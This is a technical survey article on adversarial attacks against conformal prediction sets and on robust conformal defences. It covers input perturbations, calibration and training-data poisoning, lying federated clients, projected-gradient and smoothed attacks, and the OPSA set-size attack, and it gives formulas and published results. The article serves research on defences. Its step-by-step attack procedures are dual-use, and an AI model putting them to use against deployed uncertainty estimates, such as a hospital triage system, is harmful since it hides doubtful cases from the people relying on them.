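# Adversarial attacks on conformal prediction and robust conformal methods

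## What conformal prediction guarantees, and the attacks considered

Conformal prediction is a method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of possible answers. The set contains the correct answer with a probability that the user picks in advance, commonly 90% or 95%. An image classifier might return the single label "fox squirrel" for a clear photograph and five labels for a blurred one, so the size of the set indicates how uncertain the prediction is. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed the method from the late 1990s on. It has since spread through machine learning, largely because it works with any model and makes few assumptions about the data.

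Conformal prediction requires only that the examples used to calibrate it and the examples it is later applied to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. An adversary who tampers with either group can break this condition. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who uses the size of the prediction set to decide which cases need a second look. An attacker who can make the sets too small hides doubtful cases from the doctor, and one who can make them too large causes many false alarms.

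### The split conformal procedure

Nearly all work on attacks concerns split conformal prediction, the most widely used variant. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a procedure that comes to four steps:

1. Fit a model on one part of the labelled data, and keep it fixed from then on. Hold out $n$ other labelled examples as the calibration set.
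2. Choose a nonconformity score $S(x, y)$, a number that is large when label $y$ fits input $x$ badly according to the model. Compute $S_i = S(X_i, Y_i)$ for each calibration example, using its true label.
3. Pick an acceptable error rate $\alpha$. Sort the $n$ scores and take the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $\tau$.
4. For a new input $x$, score every possible label and return those at or below the threshold: $C(x) = \{y : S(x, y) \le \tau\}$.

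The probability that $C(x)$ contains the true label is the coverage, and its target is $1 - \alpha$.

Two scores recur throughout the literature on classification. Write $\hat f(x)_y$ for the probability that the model assigns to label $y$. The first score is one minus that probability,

$$S_{\text{HPS}}(x, y) = 1 - \hat f(x)_y,$$

which Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, call HPS, for "homogeneous prediction sets". The second, APS ("adaptive prediction sets"), ranks the labels from most to least probable and adds up the probabilities down to and including $y$. If a model gives three labels probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their HPS scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and their APS scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. Many papers use a randomized APS that multiplies the label's own probability by a uniform random number between 0 and 1:

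$$S_{\text{APS}}(x, y) = \sum_{y'} \hat f(x)_{y'}\, \mathbf 1\big[\hat f(x)_{y'} > \hat f(x)_y\big] + u \cdot \hat f(x)_y .$$

The random factor breaks ties between scores. HPS yields the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. APS reduces that imbalance but produces larger sets. In regression, the usual score is the absolute error $|y - \hat f(x)|$, which makes the set the interval $\hat f(x) \pm \tau$.

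Some authors instead use a conformity score, where a larger value means a better fit and the prediction set includes every label whose score is at or above the threshold. Negating the score converts one convention into the other.

### The rank argument

For $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $(1 - 0.1)(99 + 1) = 90$, so $\tau$ is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. The true label of a test example adds a 100th score. If no two of the 100 scores are equal, the prediction set contains the true label exactly when at most 89 calibration scores are below the true label's score, or equivalently, when that score is among the 90 smallest of the 100.

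None of these 100 examples was used to train the model, and the same function $S$ produced every score, so if the examples are exchangeable, the scores are too. The test score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so coverage is exactly 90/100.

For other values of $n$, the same reasoning gives coverage of $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil / (n+1)$. Rounding up can put this slightly above $1-\alpha$. With $n = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, the threshold is the 91st smallest score and coverage is 91/101, or about 90.1%. The excess is at most $1/(n+1)$ when the scores have a continuous distribution, and ties can only raise coverage. With very few calibration examples, the required score may not exist, in which case the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label. This happens for $n = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, which would require the 9th smallest of 8 scores.

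The coverage guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, but not necessarily independent. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that draws without replacement from a finite pool are too. The guarantee also holds regardless of the model's accuracy. If $S$ returned pure noise in a ten-class problem, each label would enter the set with probability about 0.9, so the average set would have the right coverage but be useless, because it would hold about nine of the ten labels. Since a bad model produces large sets, evaluations of every method in this field have to report both coverage and set size.

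The 90% is an average over both the draw of the calibration set and the future inputs. Once a calibration set has fixed $\tau$, coverage over future inputs is a fixed number that may be above or below 90%. For continuous scores, Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this number across calibration sets as $\text{Beta}(n + 1 - l,\, l)$, with $l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$. In the running example that is $\text{Beta}(90, 10)$, which has mean 0.9 and a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so an unlucky draw could leave a user with 86% coverage. At $n = 1000$, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%.

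The other average is over test inputs. If group A makes up 90% of a population and group B 10%, sets that always cover people in A and never cover people in B meet a 90% guarantee. Statisticians call this average guarantee marginal coverage. Guaranteeing coverage for each individual input is much stronger, and no method can do it in general without further assumptions.

### Altered test inputs

An adversary may try to push the true label out of a conformal predictor's prediction set (a coverage-lowering attack) or to add so many wrong labels that the set is useless (a set-inflating attack). Which of these attacks are possible depends on what the adversary can modify.

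The most studied adversary leaves the training and calibration data alone and changes the test input after the model and threshold are fixed. For images the standard limit on the change is a norm ball,

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{\tilde x : \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation radius, small enough that the correct label stays the same. The adversary picks any $\tilde x$ in the ball. If it raises the score of the true label above $\tau$, that label drops out, and the test score no longer has a uniformly random rank among the others. Gendler and colleagues saw coverage fall from 90% to about 30% this way on the image dataset CIFAR-10. Lowering the scores of wrong labels instead inflates the set.

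A norm suits pixels but not graphs or other binary data, where an attacker adds or removes whole links or features. For such data, *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) counts flipped bits and lets the adversary turn at most $r_a$ zeros into ones and at most $r_d$ ones into zeros. Separate budgets make sense because the data are mostly zeros, so for a node with five links, deleting one is a much bigger change than adding one of the thousands it lacks.

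A defender sees only the altered input $\tilde x$ and must work out which clean inputs $x$ could have produced it. With a norm, if $\tilde x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, then $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\tilde x$, so the same ball works in both directions. The bit-flip ball is asymmetric when the budgets for adding and deleting bits differ. If an adversary may add up to one bit and delete up to two, recovering the clean input may require adding up to two and deleting up to one. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) therefore defines an inverted ball around the altered input, with the two budgets swapped.

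### Robust coverage

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also write down the condition that a defence against altered test inputs should meet. Let $\bar C$ be the defended prediction set and $B$ either kind of ball. Then $\bar C$ has robust coverage if

$$\Pr\Big[\, Y_{n+1} \in \bar C(\tilde x) \ \text{ for every } \tilde x \in B(X_{n+1}) \Big] \ \ge\ 1 - \alpha .$$

With probability at least $1 - \alpha$ over the random draw of a clean calibration set and a clean test example, the true label belongs to the prediction set at every input that the adversary could substitute for the clean test input.

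The phrase "for every" sits inside the probability, so the guarantee covers an attacker who chooses a different substitution for each image. If ten noise patterns each defeat the predictor on a different tenth of all images, coverage is 90% when any one pattern is applied to every image, but zero when the attacker picks the pattern that works on each image. This predictor would fail the guarantee, because an example counts as covered only if no allowed substitution defeats it. The guarantee therefore holds even if the adversary knows everything, including the model, the threshold, the true label and the defence itself. Gendler and colleagues, who proposed the first conformal method with a guarantee of this type, likewise require it to hold for any attack algorithm, any data distribution and any classifier, however inaccurate.

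The definition has three limits. Its guarantee is still an average over draws, so a robust predictor can consistently fail one subgroup. The guarantee does not hold against an attacker who goes beyond the ball, and the defender usually chooses $\varepsilon$ without much evidence about real attackers. The definition also does not restrict set size, so a predictor that always returns every label has perfect robust coverage. It therefore addresses only attacks that lower coverage, not those that enlarge the sets, a gap that Li and colleagues criticize in earlier robust methods.

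### Corrupted calibration data

Every prediction uses the same threshold, computed from $n$ calibration examples, so an adversary who can change those examples affects all later predictions. Zargarbashi and colleagues let the adversary change up to $k$ of them. In feature poisoning it may move the features of up to $k$ examples, each within a ball like the ones above. In label poisoning it may change up to $k$ labels. The guarantee must hold for the worst such change, so here too the adversary may know the model and all the clean scores. It can lower $\tau$, and so reduce coverage, by making calibration examples look easier than they are, or raise $\tau$ and enlarge the sets by making them look harder. Zargarbashi and colleagues defend against the loss of coverage. They also consider an adversary who corrupts the calibration set and then alters test inputs.

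A budget on edits to existing examples does not cover an attacker who inserts or deletes examples. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) allows both, up to a count of $r_t$ in the training data and $r_c$ in the calibration data. Changing a label counts as one. Changing an example's features counts as two, a deletion plus an insertion, but the change can be arbitrarily large.

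They also judge success by the prediction set for a single input, whereas robust coverage is an average over inputs. A set is "coverage reliable" if no poisoning within the budget can remove a label from it, and "size reliable" if none can add one, which covers both of the adversary's aims. Neither kind of reliability implies robust coverage, and robust coverage implies neither. For example, a coverage-reliable set may lack the true label if it lacked it before the attack.

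### Corrupted training data

An attacker who poisons only the training data cannot lower average coverage, because the rank argument holds for any model, including one trained on poisoned data, as long as the calibration and test examples stay exchangeable. This makes it less obvious what the attacker gains. Li and colleagues treat the unchanged coverage as an advantage for the attacker, since a user who monitors coverage will not notice the attack.

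An attacker can still manipulate the size of the prediction sets and who gets covered. The adversary considered here can insert a limited number of manipulated examples into the training data but cannot alter test inputs. It aims either for overconfidence, giving chosen victims sets that are too small, or for underconfidence, giving them sets that are too large. In the version worked out in detail, the attack enlarges the victims' sets while keeping the top prediction correct and the true label in the set. The same method can also lower coverage for one subgroup while maintaining overall coverage.

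This is a concrete attack rather than a worst-case definition, so it needs assumptions about what the adversary knows. In the main setting, which is black-box, the adversary doesn't know the victim's model parameters or training data, but it can train a comparable model on a separate dataset from the same distribution. In the white-box setting, it has the training data and the network architecture.

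### Lying clients

In federated calibration, several clients, such as hospitals, each hold calibration examples that they cannot share. Each client sends a summary of its scores to a server, which estimates one common threshold. If every client is honest, coverage stays close to the target $1 - \alpha$. With $K$ clients and $N$ examples in total, and ignoring the error from summarizing, it lies between $1 - \alpha$ and $1 - \alpha + K/(N+K)$ for test points drawn from a suitable mixture of the clients' populations.

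In *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024) consider Byzantine clients, which may report anything to the server. These malicious clients can submit arbitrary histograms in place of their true score distributions, without corrupting any data. The paper assumes that the server already knows how many examples each client has, so a client cannot exaggerate its count, and that honest clients outnumber malicious ones. The first assumption is easy to defend when the server learned the sample counts during training. The second has no such support, but it is common in work on Byzantine failures.

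A lying client can pursue either aim. If scores run from 0 to 1, reporting all zeros lowers the threshold and reporting all ones raises it. Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, call the all-zeros report an "efficiency attack", although it lowers coverage, and the all-ones report a "coverage attack", although it widens the intervals. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the same labels. Both papers add a random attack, in which clients send noisy or random scores without pursuing either aim in particular.

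Lari and colleagues also let malicious clients interfere earlier, during federated training. Their theory covers a fairly weak attack in which each malicious client has a fixed probability per round of adding Gaussian noise to the update it sends, regardless of which parameters it shares in that round. They leave adversaries who adapt to the choice of shared parameters to future work.

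## Why exchangeability gives no protection against an adversary

The rank argument fits in one line. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024), which deals with inputs that people alter strategically, spells it out for standard conformal prediction. With $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ and no ties,

$$\Pr[S_{n+1} \le \tau] \;=\; \Pr[\operatorname{rank}(S_{n+1}) \le k] \;=\; \Pr[U \le k] \;=\; \frac{k}{n+1},$$

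where $U$ is uniform on $1, \dots, n+1$.

The first equality is a fact about sorted lists and holds for any numbers, attacked or not. The second replaces the rank with a uniform random number, and is the only step that uses exchangeability. An adversary who replaces $X_{n+1}$ with $\tilde x$ changes the last score but not the other $n$, so the rank is no longer uniform. With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, suppose an attack raises the rank of the true label's score by ten whenever that rank is 90 or lower. True labels whose scores would have ranked 81st to 90th now fall outside the prediction set, and coverage drops to 80%.

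Let $F_{\text{clean}}(s)$ be the probability that a clean example's true label scores at most $s$, and $F_{\text{adv}}(s)$ the same probability after the attack. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, writes coverage under attack at a fixed threshold $\tau$ as $F_{\text{adv}}(\tau)$. Calibration sets $\tau$ so that $F_{\text{clean}}(\tau)$ is about 0.9, which does not constrain $F_{\text{adv}}(\tau)$.

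For the strongest adversary, Li also gives the exact loss. Let $G(x, y)$ be the most that any allowed change to $x$ can raise the score of $y$. Then

$$\text{coverage lost} \;=\; \Pr\big[\, \tau - G(X,Y) < S(X,Y) \le \tau \,\big].$$

The adversary can make the prediction set miss the true label when the label's clean score is below the threshold $\tau$ by less than the adversary can add to it. If it can add at most 0.05, and 12% of clean scores lie within 0.05 below $\tau$, it can reduce coverage by at most 12 percentage points. Exchangeability does not limit how much the adversary can add or how many clean scores lie that close to the threshold.

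### From 90% coverage to none

A small artificial example shows how bad this can get. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has three coordinates $(a, b, d)$. The first, $a = Y$, is a large feature from which any human could read the label. The second, $b = 0.001 \cdot Y$, is a very faint copy of it. The third, $d$, is uniform between 0 and 1, independent of the label, and stands for how difficult the example is. The model ignores $a$ and goes by the sign of $b$:

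$$S(x, y) = \begin{cases} d & \text{if } b \text{ has the same sign as } y, \\ 1 + d & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On clean data the true label's score is $d$, so with $n = 99$ coverage is exactly 90%. The threshold is near 0.9 and always below 1, so the wrong label, which scores above 1, never enters the prediction set. The predictor returns the true label alone 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

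Now the adversary flips the sign of $b$. This moves the input by 0.002 and leaves $a$ unchanged, so the correct label stays the same. The true label now scores $1 + d$, which is above the threshold for every possible calibration set, so coverage is zero. The wrong label scores $d$ and takes the true label's place. Set sizes have the same distribution as before, so a user who monitors them would not detect the attack.

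More calibration data would only give a more precise estimate of $\tau$, near 0.9. Assuming that the clean examples are independent would not help either, because they already are. Real classifiers can come close to this failure. The strongest attack in Li's experiments cut coverage from about 95% to below 1%.

### Bounding the loss by total variation

Statisticians have several ways to handle test data that differ from calibration data, and it is natural to hope that one of them covers attacks. The most general comes from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let $R$ be the list of all $n+1$ scores, and $R^{(i)}$ the list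 of scores after the test example and the $i$-th calibration example trade places. For standard conformal prediction,

$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(R, R^{(i)}\big).$$

No assumption about the data is necessary. If the examples are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the usual guarantee returns.

In the two-label example, calibration scores are all below 1 and attacked scores are all above 1, so every total variation distance equals 1. The lower bound on coverage is then $0.9 - 0.99$, which is negative. Barber and colleagues note that the result is meaningless when the distances are very large. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) sharpens the bound by replacing total variation with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. This distance is often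 much smaller than total variation, but in this example it also equals 1.

Barber and colleagues also let the user give less weight to calibration examples that seem less relevant. This works well on gradual drift. On Australian electricity data with a 90% target, weights that favour recent examples raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. The sign flip leaves no examples to favour, because no calibration example resembles the attacked input. Setting all the weights to zero closes the coverage gap, but only because the prediction set then contains every label.

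The bound is more useful against an adversary who can alter only a few inputs. If the adversary can alter at most 2% of them, the score distribution moves by at most 0.02 in total variation, and a simpler bound that Li proves for independent examples guarantees coverage of at least 88%. The defender still has to know this fraction. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating the distance impractical without access to the two densities. An observed drop in coverage gives only a lower bound on the distance, and only for the attack that caused the drop.

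### Reweighting for covariate shift

If the defender knows how the input distribution has changed, it can correct for the change. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration score by the likelihood ratio $w(x) = \tilde p(x) / p(x)$, where $p$ is the density of calibration inputs and $\tilde p$ that of test inputs. An input twice as common at test time as in calibration gets twice the weight. This restores coverage to $1 - \alpha$ if the ratio is known and the distribution of labels given the input is the same in the calibration and test data.

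An attack can break either condition. In the two-label example, attacked inputs never occur in clean data, so $\tilde p$ is zero at every calibration example. All the weight goes to the test point, so the prediction set contains both labels.

The condition on labels fails whenever the adversary uses the true label to choose how to change the input. For example, a blurred image might be equally likely to show a cat or a dog. If the adversary changes it one way for cats and another way for dogs, the result is two different images. The probability of "cat" given the image was 50%, and it is now 100% for one image and 0% for the other.

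Li tested estimated weights on a language model that classifies network traffic, with a coverage target of 95%. The test inputs had random changes to the features that an attacker controls, and a logistic regression estimated the ratio by learning to tell clean inputs from changed ones. On one dataset, coverage was 39.0% without weights and 38.6% with them. On another, the weights raised coverage from 9% to 51%, but under larger changes three repetitions gave 16%, 73% and 64%. Li attributes this to clean and changed inputs being so easy to separate that a few calibration examples received nearly all the weight. The study is a single-author preprint with 300 calibration examples per run, but its conditions favored the weights because the changes were random and the estimator could see the changed inputs.

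The defender could instead apply the attack to the calibration data. If the attack is a known random process, independent of the examples, this makes the scores exchangeable again. Li recovered about 95% coverage this way, though on the hardest dataset the prediction sets contained more than four of the five labels. But when the attacker tried 20 random changes per input and kept the most damaging one, coverage fell to between 76% and 88%. Calibrating on that attack would restore coverage against it, but the attacker could then switch to another.

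### Divergence balls

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, do not ask for the test distribution, only for a limit on how different it is. They measure the difference with an f-divergence,

$$D_f(P \,\|\, P_0) = \int f\!\left(\frac{dP}{dP_0}\right) dP_0,$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution of calibration scores, $P$ that of test scores, and $f$ a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The aim is coverage for every $P$ within divergence $\rho$. They prove that the worst-case threshold is an ordinary quantile of the clean scores at a higher level, which depends only on $f$, $\rho$ and $\alpha$. For $f(t) = \tfrac12 (t-1)^2$ and a 90% target, that level is the $\beta$ that solves $\beta - \sqrt{2\rho\beta(1-\beta)} = 0.9$. A radius of $\rho = 0.01$ raises it from 90% to about 93.5%, and $\rho = 0.1$ raises it to about 97.3%.

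This takes little compute and protects against any reweighting of the scores within the radius. But their coverage theorem requires the true divergence to be finite, and an attack can violate that condition. An f-divergence depends on how probable each value is under the two distributions, but not on how far apart the values are. If the attack moves scores to values that clean scores never take, the divergences that Cauchois and colleagues use are infinite. This happens in the two-label example, and would still happen if the faint feature were a thousand times fainter.

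*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) points out the same restriction and uses balls that account for distance. The problem is milder when clean and attacked scores overlap, because the divergence between scores can be finite even if the divergence between inputs is infinite. The defender would still have to choose $\rho$, and Gendler and colleagues note that f-divergences are known to be hard to estimate.

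### Updating the threshold online

Online methods assume much less about the adversary. In the protocol of Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, each round goes as follows:

1. The learner chooses a score function, which the adversary may see.
2. The adversary, who may take all earlier rounds into account, chooses a joint distribution for the next input and label. The learner receives the input.
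3. The learner picks a threshold and outputs the prediction set.
4. The learner finds out the true label.

This setting has no perturbation radius and no clean distribution, but the learner still covers close to the target fraction of labels over time in each group of inputs that the user specified beforehand. The coverage error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so it is on the order of ten percentage points after 100 rounds and one after 10,000.

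The method needs the true label after every prediction, so a hospital that learns the diagnosis a year later, or never, cannot use it. The guarantee also applies only to the miss rate over many rounds. A 90% target allows 100 misses in 1,000 rounds, and the adversary can place them where they do the most harm. Robust coverage, by contrast, applies to the first test example and needs no labels after calibration.

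Long-run coverage is also a weak requirement. Bastani and colleagues observe that a learner could meet a 90% target by returning every label in 90% of rounds and nothing in the rest. They rule this out by requiring the target coverage among the rounds that used each threshold, but the sets can still be useless. If the adversary flipped the sign of $b$ in every round of the two-label example, a learner that settled on one threshold would end up near 1.9. It would then return both labels 90% of the time and only the wrong label the other 10%.

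None of these methods removes the need for a limit on what the adversary can do to each input. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that if the test point bears no resemblance to the earlier data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. Robust conformal methods add such an assumption by requiring that each perturbation stay within a given radius.

### Choosing inputs instead of changing them

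Robust coverage does not protect against an adversary who chooses which inputs to submit. It is a probability over a test example drawn at random, which the adversary can perturb only after the draw. Once the threshold is fixed, a predictor with 90% coverage misses about one natural example in ten. An adversary who submits only those examples reduces coverage to zero without perturbing any of them, so the attack works even at a perturbation radius of zero.

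The adversary has to recognise the misses, which requires the true labels and either access to the prediction sets or a good imitation of the model. With full access, the search is short. The chance of finding at least one miss among $k$ random examples is $1 - 0.9^k$, or 65% for $k = 10$ and 99% for $k = 44$. A defence that enlarges the sets makes the search longer. If it covers 98% of clean inputs, about one example in 50 is a miss instead of one in ten. The search gets somewhat shorter again if the adversary may also perturb inputs, because robust coverage at 90% allows one natural example in ten to have a perturbation that makes the set exclude the true label.

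A defender who knows how many examples the adversary will search can compensate by setting a higher coverage target. Choosing the worst of $k$ examples multiplies the miss rate by at most $k$, so a 99% target keeps coverage at or above 90% against an adversary who picks from ten. If the search is unlimited, only prediction sets that never miss are safe.

This is formally close to covariate shift, but the usual weights do not apply. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that standard covariate shift fixes the test distribution in advance, whereas an adversary who has studied the prediction sets picks inputs that depend on the calibration data. Feedback covariate shift allows that dependence, but computing its weights requires knowing the rule by which inputs are chosen. A defender does not know that rule, unlike an experimenter who selects the next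 measurement. The online method of Bastani and colleagues handles an adversary who chooses inputs, with the limits already described.

Selection can happen without any adversary. In nine regression datasets, Cauchois and colleagues made test inputs from one end of the main direction of variation more frequent, without altering any input. Prediction intervals with a 95% coverage target often covered less than that, sometimes far less.

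An attacker may not even need to search if the misses are concentrated in one class and the attacker belongs to it. In Li's traffic experiments, after calibration on perturbed data, overall coverage was close to the 95% target, but coverage was as low as 48% for exploitation attacks, a rare class, and as low as 60% for credential theft on another dataset. More calibration data did not help, but a separate threshold for each class raised these two figures to 98% and 94%.

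*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes two drawbacks of separate thresholds: the sets grow on average, and each threshold is based on fewer examples. For a class with nine calibration examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores, and coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The defender must also name the groups in advance, and an adversary can still search for misses within each group.

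## Attacks on test inputs: lost coverage and inflated sets

An adversary who alters inputs, instead of searching for ones that the predictor already misses, has an optimization problem to solve. For an input $x$ with true label $y$, it wants the point in the ball where the true label fits worst:

$$\max_{\tilde x \in B_\varepsilon(x)} S(\tilde x, y).$$

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large neural network, so attacks settle for a point that is nearly as bad.

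### Projected gradient descent

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, the attack climbs. The gradient of the score with respect to the input gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the score fastest, and the attack follows it in short steps:

1. Start at $x$, or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla S(\tilde x, y)$ at the current point and move a distance $\eta$ along it, to $z = \tilde x + \eta\, g / \|g\|_2$.
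3. If $z$ is outside the ball, project it back to the nearest point inside, $x + \varepsilon (z - x)/\|z - x\|_2$. Clip any pixel that has left the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 10 to 100 times.

The adversary needs the true label and the model's parameters but not the threshold $\tau$, because the highest score it can reach is the best choice for any $\tau$.

Maximizing the HPS score, $1 - \hat f(x)_y$, is the same as an ordinary attack on a classifier. Such attacks maximize the cross-entropy loss $-\log \hat f(x)_y$, which is largest at the same inputs as the HPS score.

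With APS, by contrast, an attack that lowers the true label's probability can make that label easier to cover. Suppose the attack lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6. The label still ranks first, so its randomized APS score is its own probability times a uniform random number, and the average score falls from 0.45 to 0.30. The score jumps only when another label overtakes the true one. If the true label has probability 0.4 and a rival has 0.6, the average score is 0.8.

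PGD does not necessarily find the worst perturbation, so coverage measured under a PGD attack is only an upper bound on robust coverage.

### Lost accuracy is not lost coverage

An attack can change the top prediction, the usual criterion for success against a classifier, without affecting coverage. If $\tau = 0.9$, HPS admits every label with a probability of at least 0.1. An attack that lowers the true label from 0.7 to 0.3 and raises a rival to 0.6 changes the top prediction, but the true label stays in the set. With a stricter threshold, an attack can remove the true label without changing the top prediction. If $\tau = 0.3$, labels need a probability of at least 0.7, so lowering the true label from 0.8 to 0.6 leaves the prediction correct but the set empty.

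Both cases show up in the measurements that Gendler and colleagues published in 2022. They calibrated on clean images with the HPS score and a 90% target, then attacked the test images with PGD:

| Data and network | Radius $\varepsilon$ | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attacked coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 0.125 | 93.1% | 55.0% | about 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.125 | 89.9% | 26.7% | 27.3% |
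| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.125 | 71.0% | 12.2% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 75.7% | 19.6% | 38.0% |

On CIFAR-100, coverage under attack is 17 percentage points higher than accuracy, so for at least 17% of the attacked images the top prediction is wrong but the set still contains the true label. A model with 71% accuracy can reach 90% coverage only with a threshold loose enough to admit second- and third-ranked labels, and some of these remain in the set under attack.

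VGG-19 shows the opposite. It classifies 93.1% of clean images correctly, more than the target coverage, so its threshold has to reject some correct predictions. Under attack, it still classified 55% of the images correctly, but its prediction sets contained the true label for only about 30%. For roughly a quarter of the images, then, the model ranked the true label first but the set was empty, because HPS admits labels in order of probability and excludes all of them if it excludes the top one.

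The perturbations were tiny. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.125 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.002, roughly half a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

These networks are old and were trained without protection against attacks, so the table shows how attacks affect an undefended predictor and is not an estimate for current image models. Gendler and colleagues also attacked predictors whose thresholds they had raised using the divergence method of Cauchois and colleagues, with the divergence estimated from clean data. Coverage stayed below the 90% target on a ResNet trained on clean images and on two trained with light noise, and reached it only on the network trained with the most noise.

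### Attacking a noise-averaged score

Many defences replace the score with its average over random noise added to the input,

$$\bar S(x, y) = \mathbb E_{v}\big[S(x + v, y)\big], \qquad v \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Ordinary PGD is a poor test of such a defence. It follows the slope of $S$ at a single point, and a slope that depends on fine local detail can vanish once noise blurs the surroundings. The adversary should follow the slope of $\bar S$ instead. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attack draws $m$ noise samples at each step and computes

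$$g = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla S(\tilde x + v_j, y).$$

The rest of the procedure stays the same, but each step takes $m$ gradient computations instead of one, so 20 steps with 64 noise samples take 1,280 per image. Gendler and colleagues use this kind of attack under the name SmoothAdv. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, call it PGDSmooth and report that it is stronger than PGD against noise-averaged scores.

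They plot coverage against the attack's radius for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a noise scale of $\sigma = 0.5$ and a clean calibration set. They attack the standard predictor with PGD and the noise-based ones with PGDSmooth. The standard predictor's coverage falls drastically at perturbations too small to see. The noise-based predictors lose less coverage, even when their thresholds aren't adjusted for an attack. Similarly, in the 2022 experiments, noise-averaged HPS scores with an unadjusted threshold gave coverage between 86.8% and 88.1% at the radii in the table above.

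That difference is not due to averaging alone, because Gendler and colleagues paired the averaged scores with networks trained on noisy images, and such networks resist attack better even without averaging. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet trained on noisy images kept 65.2% accuracy under attack, against 26.7% for the one trained on clean images, but its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 75.2% against 89.9%.

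A predictor can also add a single noise sample to each input and skip the averaging. The adversary must then choose $\tilde x$ before seeing the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues prove a lower bound on coverage in this setting. For $\sigma = 0.5$, it implies that coverage calibrated to 90% cannot fall below about 78% at radius 0.25, or about 61% at radius 0.5. They describe the bound as very conservative. But it holds only on average over the noise, and they point out that an adversary can break coverage if the noise is fixed. A deployed system that reused one random seed would be open to this attack.

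### OPSA, an attack on set size

The attacks so far try to exclude the true label from the prediction set. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OPSA ("optimal size attack"), which instead tries to make the sets too large to be useful.

The size of a prediction set is a count, $\sum_k \mathbf 1[S(\tilde x, k) \le \tau]$, over all labels $k$. A count has no useful gradient, since a small change to the input usually leaves it unchanged. Bao and colleagues therefore replace each yes-or-no term with a sigmoid, $\operatorname{sig}(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In terms of nonconformity scores, the resulting soft set size is

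$$M_T(\tilde x, \tau) = \sum_{k} \operatorname{sig}\!\left(\frac{\tau - S(\tilde x, k)}{T}\right).$$

A label whose score is well below the threshold adds nearly 1 to the soft size, and a label whose score is well above it adds nearly 0. The temperature $T$ sets how gradual the change is, and the soft size approaches the actual set size as $T$ shrinks towards zero. The score is computed from the network's logits, its raw outputs before conversion to probabilities, and a higher logit gives a lower score.

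This formula still contains $\tau$, which the attacker may not know, because it depends on the defender's choice of $\alpha$. OPSA puts the true label's own score in its place:

$$\max_{\tilde x} \ \sum_{k} \operatorname{sig}\!\left(\frac{S(\tilde x, y) - S(\tilde x, k)}{T}\right).$$

The term for the true label is always one half. Every other term is near 1 if its label fits better than the true one and near 0 if it fits worse, so the attack maximizes a smooth count of the wrong labels that outrank the true label. A prediction set that contains the true label must also contain every label with a lower score. If six wrong labels outrank the true one, any set that covers it has at least seven labels, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

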